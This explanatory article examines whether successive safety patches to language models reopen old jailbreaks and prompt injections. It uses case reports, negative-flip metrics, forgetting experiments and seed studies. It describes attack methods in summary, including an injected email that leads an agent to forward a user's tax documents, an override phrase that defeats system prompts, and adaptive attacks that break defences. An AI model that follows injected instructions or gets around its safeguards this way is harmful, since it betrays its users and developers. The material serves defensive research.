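# Do Successive AI Safety Fixes Reopen Old Attacks?

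## What a safety patch is and what counts as a regression

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train their models to refuse certain requests, including those for help with building weapons or breaking into computers. A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is more often the victim than the attacker. An attacker puts text, often hidden, into a web page or a file, and a model that reads it follows the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent (a model that can click and type on the user's behalf) to summarise unread email. One message tells the agent to forward tax documents to an outside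 address, and the agent does so.

A safety patch is any change a developer makes to stop a known attack. Each patch alters a system that earlier patches have already altered, so a new fix might undo an old one. Software engineers call this regression. Testing for it in language models takes care, because old attacks can seem to return for several reasons, and most of them don't involve a new patch undoing an old one.

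### From discovery to release

One repair from June 2026 is unusually well documented. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting the model that got past its safeguards. It identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and put export controls on the model on June 12. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

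Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the next two weeks. The company reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and ran the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, so Anthropic judged the bypass minor. It distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class. Anthropic still patched the bypass by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it flags. The reported technique then failed in over 99% of cases, but the new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and found them very strong, and Anthropic redeployed the model on July 1.

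The 99% is Anthropic's own figure and covers only the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic gives no figure for older jailbreaks under the new classifier, so readers can't tell whether the patch weakened defenses against those jailbreaks.

Reproducing an attack takes more than the prompt. *PatchBench* (2026), a collection of jailbreaks for testing repairs, includes only pairs of a prompt and a harmful answer that a specific model actually produced. It excludes vague or suggestive answers because testers couldn't tell whether a patch had removed anything if the original answer was borderline.

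OpenAI's loop looks much the same. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, describes it as "we reproduce, mitigate and retest". The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result. The best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search found had an ASR of 10.0% on a set of hacking tasks, and 0% after further mitigations.

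A patch can also go untested. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, developed a universal jailbreak for the earlier GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI responded by updating its safeguards several times, but the news site The Decoder reported that a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

### Where a patch goes

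A developer can patch the model's weights, its system prompt or the filters around it. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that the model uses to turn an input into an output. To patch them, the developer trains the model further. Refusal training uses harmful requests paired with refusals or safe answers, while adversarial training uses attacks against the model so that it learns to resist them. In December 2025, OpenAI used adversarial training on the agent built into its Atlas browser. An automated attacker found prompt injections that worked, and OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against them and released it to all Atlas users. Because the model uses the same weights for every answer, training against one attack can also change its behaviour on unrelated inputs.

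The system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before the user's text. Adding or rewriting rules there (prompt hardening) does not change the model's weights and takes effect as soon as the developer updates the prompt, so it suits quick fixes. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that updates to the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, had largely dealt with some safety issues, and that it was working on a training fix for future releases. A system prompt fix applies only to conversations that use the updated prompt, so it does not reach products that other companies build on the same model with their own system prompts.

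Filters change neither the model nor its instructions. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI runs a fast classifier that picks out conversations on biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a second, slower model, which decides whether to block the answer. The two larger GPT-5.6 models have another filter that monitors the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while writing, and pauses the answer if they look like the start of something harmful. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train this filter separately for each one. Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold for its own filters to catch requests that are probably harmless, which stops more attacks but also annoys more users.

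The public uses the model and its system-level safeguards together, and developers can shift their emphasis between the two. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it had mainly strengthened the system-level safeguards for GPT-5.6, then invested further in the model itself for its successor, Astra. A model's name therefore does not fully identify a version. An attack can start working on the bare model while a filter still stops it in the product, and a looser filter can let an attack through even though the weights have not changed.

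### Why an old attack seems to work again

A regression is an attack that an earlier version of a system blocked and a later version of the same system lets through. Establishing one requires testing the same attack on both versions. Public reports often include only the later test, in which someone tries an attack that everyone believes is fixed and it works. OpenAI also uses "regression" more loosely in its system card, for a drop in an average score, which need not involve any attack that a patch had stopped.

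An attack that succeeds after a patch is often a variant, a changed form of the patched attack that the patch never covered. While testing GPT-5.6, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific ones it received, and it reports that the institute expects further testing to turn up similar ones. If it does, the patches will have covered only part of the weakness, but none will have stopped working. Ordinary software has the same problem. In the experiments in *P2Patch* (2026), a paper on automatic repair of security flaws, two runs in five exposed a way around a patch that had already passed its check.

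Small changes in wording can get a prompt past a safeguard. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), an exploratory study of two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o refused more than 94% of reworded prompts, but about a third of the original prompts had at least one rewording that got through. Someone who finds such a rewording a month after a patch may well report that the old jailbreak has returned. Still, successive safeguards do seem to make attacks harder. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart that, for certain kinds of request, differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them, though the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

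Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, expect attackers to keep winning until developers change their approach. They compare the situation to memory corruption attacks, which exploit a bug to overwrite values in a running program's memory. Languages such as C don't firmly separate the data a user supplies from the data that controls the program, and decades of defensive work have not ended the attacks. Language models have a similar weakness, because the developer's instructions and the user's text reach the model as one string. Jailbreaks are also easy to write, while a defence takes substantial work. So developers apply what they call "bandaids", each aimed at one attack mechanism, and leave similar routes open. If this argument is right, I would expect many variants of patched attacks.

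 It says little about regressions, and none of the paper's examples shows a blocked attack coming back.

One of those examples is a flaw that, according to Williams-King and colleagues, went unfixed for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. They write that during that time, a short phrase telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions would defeat any system prompt on OpenAI's leading models. Someone who saw the phrase work in early 2023 and again in early 2024, with several model updates in between, might have concluded that an update had reintroduced the flaw, but by the paper's account no version in that period had fixed it. The dates are uncertain because they come from an encyclopedia of internet memes and one news story, neither of which tested each model in turn. ChatGPT, which the paper names as the target, also only opened to the public in November 2022.

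The end date is also doubtful. In July 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o mini with a defence called the instruction hierarchy, which, as The Decoder explained, gives developers' instructions the highest priority. Williams-King and colleagues themselves note that jailbreaks continued to exploit the same confusion. *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* (Willison, 2024) reports Johann Rehberger's finding that the defence had little effect on common prompt injections. An injection that worked both before and after July 2024 is a flaw that OpenAI never fixed. The same is true of an attack that fails on GPT-4o mini but works on an older model that never received the new training.

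Chance also produces false regressions. Models usually choose each next word partly at random, so a model can refuse a prompt on the first try and answer it on the second. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a test of 876 harmful prompts on a single unchanged model, Llama 3.1 8B, under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (the setting that controls how random each choice is). The model's decision differed at least once for 32% of the prompts, or 27.3% when another model judged the responses. An attack that succeeds one time in twenty will look blocked to most people who try it once, but someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of seeing it work.

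### Counting negative flips

An average success rate cannot reveal regressions, because it nets losses against gains. The remedy is to compare the two versions case by case. A negative flip is a single test case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Suppose a developer keeps 1,000 stored attacks. The old model blocks 900 of them and the new one 950, so ASR falls from 10% to 5%, and the update looks like a plain improvement. The case-by-case results might be these:

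| | New model blocks | New model lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model blocks | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Old model lets through | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The new model stops 70 attacks that succeeded against the old one, but it lets through 20 that the old one stopped, which are called negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the probability that the new model is wrong given that the old one was right. Here the old model stopped 900 attacks, so the rate is 20/900, or 2.2%.

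Other papers use different denominators. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper on the subject, divides by all test cases, which gives 20/1,000, or 2.0%. The gap between the two rates is small here but grows as the old model gets worse, so a published rate means little without its denominator. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips. In the example, 20 of the 50 attacks that now succeed, or 40%, failed before the update. These measures come from work on ordinary prediction errors. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea to attacks, but on image classifiers, not language models.

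Randomness can also produce spurious negative flips. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 attacks each succeed one time in ten on both the old model and the new one. With one try per version, about 18 of them (200 × 0.9 × 0.1) will fail on the old model and succeed on the new, which is nearly all of the 20. A developer can guard against this by trying each attack many times, or by running the old model twice and counting the negative flips between the two runs.

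### Static and adaptive re-tests

The count also depends on how the developer repeats the attacks. A static re-test runs the exact text of an old attack against the new version. In an adaptive re-test, a human or machine attacker reworks the old method, using the new version's replies to revise each attempt.

Stored attacks and adaptive attackers can give different results because stored text does not change in response to a defence. A stored attack may fail only because the patch catches its wording, whereas an attacker who reads the replies can learn where the defence works and where it fails, as *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measures the gap for prompt injection. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the strongest fixed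 attack on each defence had an average attack success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the strongest adaptive attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin et al. (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

A static test can also stop distinguishing between models once they reach the maximum score. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored a perfect 1.000 on OpenAI's set of known injections hidden in the output of connected apps. In August 2026 OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it trains to keep finding new strategies.

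A static re-test does make regressions easier to identify, though. If the old version reliably blocked a text and the new one lets the identical text through, that is a regression. A successful adaptive attack is harder to interpret, because the reworked attack might have beaten the old version too. To show that the new version is weaker, a tester has to give the same attacker the same number of attempts against both versions.

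## How training against a new attack can weaken an older defence

When a developer retrains a language model to resist a new attack, the training changes weights that also produce the model's resistance to older attacks, so some of that resistance may disappear. Researchers use the term catastrophic forgetting when a network loses behaviour it learned earlier as it trains on something new. Experiments show that image classifiers and malware detectors can lose resistance to older attacks in this way, but the evidence for language models is more mixed.

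### Shared weights and conflicting gradients

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss is the direction of weight change that would raise it fastest, and each training step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. If the developer trains only on a new attack B, the loss does not include an older attack A, so training will lower the loss on B even if that raises the loss on A.

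Let g be the gradient of the loss on A, h the gradient of the loss on B, and η the step size. After one small step of training on B,

change in the loss on A ≈ −η (g · h)

The inner product g · h multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. A training step against B also improves the defence against A if the inner product is positive, but weakens it if the inner product is negative.

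A toy model has two weights and faces two attacks. Attack A wraps a harmful request in very formal language, and attack B wraps one in slang. Two numbers represent each prompt, the first for how harmful the topic looks and the second for how formal the wording is. A is (1, 2) and B is (1, −2). The model multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results to get a score s, and refuses with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Earlier training against A has left both weights at 1. A therefore scores 3 and B scores −1, so the model refuses A 95% of the time and B only 27%.

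The developer now trains on B alone, using the standard loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of refusing. The gradients are about (−0.047, −0.095) for A and (−0.73, 1.46) for B, and their inner product is about −0.10. Each training step raises the weight on harmfulness and lowers the weight on formality by twice as much.

| Stage of training on B | Weights | Refuses A | Refuses B |
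|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | 95% | 27% |
| Midway | (1.5, 0) | 82% | 82% |
| End | (2, −1) | 50% | 98% |

A model with weights of (4, 0) would refuse both attacks 98% of the time, and training on A and B together would push the weights towards values like these. Training against B could also strengthen the defence against A if the harmful topic stood out more in both prompts. For example, if the prompts were (3, 2) and (3, −2), their inner product would be positive, so an update that made the model more likely to refuse B would also make it more likely to refuse A.

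The formula is only a first-order approximation. A thoroughly trained defence is near a minimum of its loss, where g is close to zero and the inner product is of little use for predicting damage. The damage then depends on curvature, because the loss on A grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights move in any direction in which that loss curves. Large updates can therefore weaken an old defence even if the gradients did not conflict at the start.

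In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a language model facts about 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. They observed that the gradients for the old and new questions pointed in opposite directions at the start of the new task. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

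### Repeated prompts and gradient damping

A defence that constantly updates a model while it is in use could also cause catastrophic forgetting. Partly for this reason, *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) leaves the main model unchanged and instead trains a small separate model, which rewrites each prompt before the main model sees it. The defence is designed for iterative jailbreaks, in which the attacker's program repeatedly rewrites a refused prompt, using the model's replies as a guide. Whenever the main model refuses during the attack, the system treats the prompt as harmful and trains the rewriter to make that refusal more likely.

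The attacker's prompts are very similar, so they produce similar gradients. The updates add up in one direction, and the rewriter overfits to a narrow family of wordings. Past-Direction Gradient Damping (PDGD) limits this drift. It keeps a running average of past gradients, then multiplies the part of each new gradient that lies along that average by 0.01 and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. If past gradients pointed along (1, 0) and the new one is (3, 1), the rewriter trains on (0.03, 1).

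One of the attacks, PAIR, uses a second language model to revise the prompt up to 20 times. It succeeded 98% of the time against an undefended Llama 3, 61% of the time when the model had a rewriter that did not update, and 31% of the time when it had the full method. Kaneko and colleagues then removed the method's components one at a time. Removing PDGD raised attack success on Llama 3 by 10.9 percentage points. Removing the ordinary regularisation term, which penalises distance from the rewriter's starting weights, raised it by only 1.9 points, and removing replay of earlier training prompts raised it by 1.1 points.

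These figures measure the success of the attack under way at the time, so they don't show whether PDGD keeps older attacks blocked. Its design suggests it would give limited help against them, because each update cuts the weight of every earlier gradient in the running average by a fifth. After 20 updates, about 1% of that weight remains, so a patch from the previous month would have almost no influence on what PDGD damps.

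### Image classifiers trained on one attack after another

The clearest evidence that one defence can displace another comes from image classifiers. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, against four attacks in turn. Each attack alters a photograph slightly so that the network mislabels it. The ℓ2 attack limits the total change to pixel values, while the ℓ∞ attack limits the change to each pixel. StAdv bends the image by shifting pixels, and ReColor shifts its colours. They trained the network against ℓ2 for 100 passes through the data, then against each new attack for 10 passes, without examples of the earlier attacks.

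The table gives the percentage of attacked images that the network still labelled correctly after each round.

| Latest training | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 |
| StAdv | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 |
| ReColor | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 |

Training against new attacks removed most of the network's defence against StAdv. Its accuracy under StAdv attack fell from 54.5% to 11.2% after one further round of training and to 3.9% after two, close to the 2.1% it scored before any StAdv training. Since gains on some images can only offset losses on others, the first drop means that at least 43% of the test images were negative flips, classified correctly before the round and incorrectly after it. The versions can be compared fairly because the researchers generated new attacks against each one.

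Resistance to ℓ2, by contrast, fell by 24 points after the StAdv round, then recovered completely in the ℓ∞ round, although that round contained no ℓ2 examples. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks both change pixel values directly, so their gradients probably point in similar directions. A later patch can evidently restore an old defence as well as damage it, depending on how similar the attacks are. The average over all four attacks conceals the damage because it rose from 37.0% after the StAdv round to 42.3% at the end, even though the StAdv defence almost vanished.

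Dai and colleagues also tried a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's raw class scores. With it, StAdv accuracy fell more slowly, but still dropped from 61.5% to 47.3% and then 25.8%. Mixing old attacks back into the training, without the penalty, left StAdv accuracy at 44.8% after the last round.

### Malware detectors after routine updates

Malware detectors are closer to deployed safety filters, because developers have to update them as attackers change their malware. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) simulated such updates on two collections of Android apps, one with 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019 and the other with about 237,000 from 2014 to 2018. They divided each collection into three-month periods, updated the detector on one period at a time, and looked for malware that the previous version had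 caught but the new one missed.

A small neural network updated only on new apps had a negative flip rate of about 3% per update on malware in both collections. Simpler linear detectors reached 6.4%, and a larger network that reads the apps' code reached 7.1%. Ghiani and colleagues calculate these rates as a share of all the malware in the test set, including malware that the old version missed.

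Methods that prevent forgetting, in the sense of a fall in average accuracy, don't necessarily prevent these negative flips. In the smaller collection, three established methods did no better than plain updating, with negative flip rates of 3.4% to 3.5% against 3.2%. A training penalty aimed at the flips roughly halved them but somewhat reduced detection.

Some flips seem to come with any retraining. Even when the researchers updated the small network on all the old data along with the new, 1.2% of malware in the smaller collection and 0.5% in the larger went undetected after an update. Forgetting old data can't explain those cases.

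Attackers could exploit the flips by reusing old attacks. *MADAR* (2025), a paper on updating malware detectors, describes a "Retrograde Malware Attack", in which attackers bring back old malware, or slightly modified copies, once the detector can no longer recognise it.

### Why refusals may interfere less

An image classifier must give different labels to different attacked images, whereas most safety patches teach a language model the same response, a refusal. Training a language model to refuse one attack may therefore make it more likely to refuse others.

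*Test-Time Immunization* (2025) includes a small test of whether training against a new attack weakens an older defence, using models that accept images. Researchers exposed a model to FigStep, which writes a harmful request inside an image, then to MM-SafetyBench, which puts harmful keywords into images, and then to FigStep again. The defence kept training throughout. The attacks succeeded 1.4%, 6.6% and 0.0% of the time, respectively, so training on the second attack did not weaken the defence against the first.

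This is a weak test of forgetting, because the defence stores past attacks and keeps training on them. In a separate, more informative experiment, training against either one of two attacks also helped against the other, though very unequally. Training only against MM-SafetyBench cut FigStep's success rate from 100% to zero, while training only against FigStep cut MM-SafetyBench's success rate from 99.8% to 84.3%.

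If refusals do reinforce one another, the greater danger to old defences would come from training that rewards compliance, such as a later round meant to reduce over-refusal or ordinary training on helpful answers. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary training in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained eight chat models further on harmless data, such as general instructions, programming tasks and maths problems, to produce 138 versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B began to explain how to rob a bank after 200 steps of training on general instructions, but still refused after 200 steps on maths problems.

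### Defences that brief retraining restores

A model that stops refusing harmful requests may still recognise them. To test this, Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model. They then applied it unchanged to the retrained versions. Using activations from the last token (a word or part of one) of each request, the probe separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

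The change appeared slightly later, at the last piece of input before the model starts its answer. There, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusal, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. The information that a request was harmful was still present in the model but had less influence on the answer. The finding comes from plain harmful requests and may not carry over to jailbreaks, which often disguise the request, so the model may not recognise the harm.

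If a model keeps what it needs for refusing, a little retraining should restore its refusals. Zheng and colleagues call such cases spurious forgetting. They trained Llama 2 7B on ten examples that recast it as a completely obedient assistant, and its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then raised it to about 99%. In their experiment with invented people, the model stopped giving facts it had learned earlier but still retained them. Brief retraining on half of the old questions restored accuracy on the other half to 96%, even at the end of training on the new task.

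Forgotten behaviour can partly return even when further training includes none of the old examples. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained models on two sets of invented facts, then on new facts whose answers overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, and then slowly declined.

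Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to a shift that moves the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction. The shift makes the model favour the kinds of answers in the new data and hides the old ones, but the differences between the old facts' representations remain. Once the model has learned the new facts, normalisation, which rescales the activations, makes further training reverse the shift. But smaller changes specific to each fact keep accumulating, and these cause the lasting loss. The study tested facts rather than attacks, though a similar shared shift might explain why ten refusals could restore Llama 2's behaviour so widely. None of these experiments tested that explanation.

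If a patch hides an older defence, the old attack works until someone notices, whether or not the model retains the knowledge needed to refuse. Spurious forgetting mainly affects how much work the repair takes.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

How much a model forgets may also depend on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, often written by people or by another model. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

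In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, and tested other abilities before and after, including resistance to jailbreaks and refusal of harmful prompts. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the trained task at least as much as supervised fine-tuning in most comparisons, and it caused much less forgetting.

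They found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting mainly because the model learns from its own current answers, known as on-policy data. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when they had a model write fresh training answers at the start of each pass through the data. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer a compatible explanation based on ordinary language and robotics tasks. The further training shifted the model's distribution of outputs on the new task, the more the model forgot, and reinforcement learning tended to find solutions close to the original model.

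Training on example answers can also teach a model more than the developer intends. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves that, for a simple linear classifier, fitting the style of correct answers can shift the boundary between right and wrong ones and so disrupt earlier predictions. The model in that proof is far simpler than a chatbot, and the paper's tasks don't involve attacks.

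*Beyond SFT* (2025) studies reasoning models trained on safety as a new task. Supervised safety training often reduced their scores on science and maths tests, while reinforcement learning gave a better balance of safety and reasoning. This comparison concerns the loss of reasoning ability, not the loss of resistance to an earlier attack.

The advantage of reinforcement learning may partly reflect poor settings for the supervised training it was compared with. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, compared two supervised runs that retrained Qwen2.5 7B to use software tools. The run with smaller steps and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but retained 9.27 points more on a set of older abilities. But in their main experiments, which tested nine older abilities including jailbreak resistance and refusal, even the best supervised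 run on bar exam questions lost an average of 9.9 points, compared with 5.4 for an on-policy method.

Most of the declines came in tests where the model has to write an answer, as it does in both safety tests. Multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable, so a developer who checks only those could miss a weakened defence. Joshi and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that could be checked without testing the old abilities, but neither how far the weights had moved nor the loss on the new task distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the rest.

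## How replacing the underlying model changes which attacks work

Many new releases are built on a newly pretrained model, so the developer has to repeat the safety training on different weights. The developer can reuse the old training data, including any attacks used in earlier patches, but not the weights that those patches adjusted. An attack that the old model refused could therefore work on its successor, even if the developer repeats every step of the training.

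### Pretraining, post-training and random seeds

In pretraining, a model starts from random weights and learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a text but has not yet learned to act as an assistant. Post-training teaches it to do that, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, including refusals. Preference optimisation often follows, using pairs of answers to make the better one in each pair more likely. Many developers then add reinforcement learning.

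A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices. In pretraining it can set the starting weights and the order of the text, and in post-training it sets the order of the examples. Two runs with the same data but different seeds can end with different weights.

### Repeating the same training

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested how much these random choices matter in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with public base models with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 25 data recipes. A recipe is a collection of text and the choices about how to filter and mix it. Each recipe had been used to pretrain three models with different seeds, for a total of 75 base models. They then gave each base model the same safety training twice, with a different seed each time, which produced 150 models.

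They then collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 prompts that wrap a harmful request in a jailbreak. They had already removed prompts that overlapped with the training data. Another model judged whether each response was a refusal. A model's non-refusal rate for a prompt is the percentage of its 20 responses that were not refusals.

Chang and colleagues correlated these rates between pairs of models. A correlation of 1 means that the two models' rates rise and fall together from prompt to prompt, even if one model is weaker overall. With only 20 responses per prompt, chance would keep the correlation below 1 even for identical models. To correct for this, they estimated each model's reliability, which is how well its rates would correlate with those from a fresh set of 20 responses. They then divided the raw correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.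 For one data recipe, models with the same base had a raw correlation of 0.930 and reliabilities of about 0.945, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.984.

The average over all 25 recipes was also 0.984 when only the post-training seed differed. It fell to 0.811 with a new pretraining seed, and to 0.779 when the data recipe changed as well. This order held in every recipe. A model's pattern of weaknesses was enough to identify the model's base among all 75 in every test, and 50 random prompts were enough to do so 98% of the time.

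The data recipe accounted for about 49% of the variation in the models' average rates of failing to refuse, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the post-training seed, though all three estimates are imprecise.

The ranking of attacks changed too. Some of the prompts used 91 attack templates, reusable wordings into which an attacker inserts a request. The same template was the most successful on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a base, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs on the same data. Near ties explain only part of this difference. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on the other 2.2% of the time if the two shared a base and 25.3% of the time if they came from different runs. A developer who uses tests on the old model to decide which attacks to patch could therefore choose the wrong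 ones for its successor.

### Carry-over rates and flip shares

Chang and colleagues also counted reliable attacks, which are those the model failed to refuse at least 90% of the time. The carry-over rate is the share of attacks reliable on one model that are also reliable on the other. The flip share is the share of all prompts that are reliable on only one of the two models. The last column of the table counts complete reversals, where the non-refusal rate is at least 90% on one model and at most 10% on the other.

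| What differs between the models | Reliable on both | Flip share | Carry-over rate | Complete reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training seed only | 16.2% | 10.8% | 75.0% | 0.0004% |
| Pretraining run | 13.2% | 17.0% | 60.9% | 0.2% |
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 12.7% | 17.9% | 58.7% | 0.4% |

Out of 1,000 prompts, 132 would be reliable attacks on both of two models trained in different runs on the same data. Another 170 would be reliable on only one of the models, about 85 on each. The first model would have about 217 reliable attacks, and 132 of them (61%) would also be reliable on the second.

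The flip share counts changes in both directions, so only about half of the flips are attacks that become reliable when one model replaces the other. Many of those are not regressions, since an attack whose success rate rises from 85% to 95% counts as a flip even though the old model hardly blocked it. Between models with the same base, almost all flips were small changes like this, and only one of 240,825 comparisons showed a complete reversal.

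Different pretraining runs produced more complete reversals, but still only about seven per pair of models among the 3,212 prompts. Three or four of these would be attacks that the old model nearly always refuses and the new one nearly always answers. The number of harmful changes is probably larger, because an attack whose success rate rises from 30% to 80% counts as neither a flip nor a complete reversal.

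Repeating identical safety training on the same base barely changes which attacks work. With a new base, most strong attacks still work, and so do some that the old model refused. Because the researchers removed prompts that overlapped with the training data, these results apply to attacks the models were not directly trained to refuse. If a developer keeps an old attack in the training data, the new model may well learn to refuse it, but the study did not test this.

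### Why two runs have different weaknesses

Retraining a base model with its original seed does not reproduce it, so a developer who wants to keep the model's pattern of weaknesses has to keep its weights. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, so the starting weights and the order of the text were the same. But graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and the tiny rounding differences this causes grow during training. In a separate test, runs with identical starting weights had diverged after one step. The safety-trained models from the original run and its two repeats correlated at only 0.844 across runs, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on the same data.

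Chang and colleagues also found a refusal direction in each of 12 models built on three base models. This direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The directions were nearly the same in models with the same base but almost perpendicular in models with different bases.

The models' refusal mechanisms may nevertheless be similar. The researchers rotated one model's refusal direction to fit another model's activations, then removed that direction from the second model. On average, this reduced refusals of plain harmful requests by about 90% as much as removing the second model's own refusal direction did.

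Runs seem to differ partly in how strongly each prompt triggers refusal. To test this, the researchers measured how far each jailbreak prompt pushed one model along its refusal direction, then edited a model from another run to match. The edit closed about half the gap between the correlation for separate runs and the correlation for models with the same base. The other half is unexplained, and the experiment covered only one data recipe.

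### Changing the safety data

A new patch usually changes the training data. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues replaced all 110,800 safety examples in the supervised stage with the same number from other public collections. Models with the same base but different safety data correlated at 0.558, well below the 0.811 for models with different bases but the same safety data. New safety data can therefore have a larger effect than a new base on which attacks work.

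The new data made the models safer overall, reducing the average non-refusal rate from 49% to 25%. The researchers don't report how many individual attacks became more successful. Nearly all of the extra disagreement came from prompts in WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks, where the correlation was 0.390, compared with 0.821 on another set of jailbreaks written by people. The original safety data included training prompts from WildJailbreak, which probably explains the difference. Most patches add examples and keep the existing data, so they may have a smaller effect than this complete replacement.

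These results may not carry over directly to commercial systems. The largest models had 1 billion parameters, none received a patch aimed at a particular attack, and post-training stopped before reinforcement learning. The judge misclassified many refusals as compliance, and correcting for this lowered the average non-refusal rate across the 150 models from 52.8% to 27.8%. But when two of the researchers labelled responses from four models, the results still agreed more closely between models with the same base than between models with different bases.

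A real successor may also differ more from its predecessor than these models did from one another. The 150 models had an average correlation of only 0.636 with the public model OLMo 2 1B, which is similar in size and post-training but had far more pretraining.

### Differences that appear during later training

Two base models can also look equally safe after their first safety training and then respond differently to the next round. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of one partly pretrained model and trained each on a different kind of text. Each copy saw 500 million more tokens, about 1% of what the model had already seen. One copy got ordinary web text, while another got safety text containing harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them.

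All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included refusals. Afterwards they scored within about one percentage point of one another on refusal, instruction following and general ability. During the next stage, preference optimisation for helpfulness, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 points for the copy trained on web text and by 24.0 points for the copy trained on safety text.

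The researchers also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded the two copies for finding greatest common divisors. Both learned the arithmetic equally well, but refusals fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and only 6.1 in the safety copy. Chang and colleagues left out their reinforcement-learning stages, which contained no safety data, but this result suggests such stages can still affect refusals.

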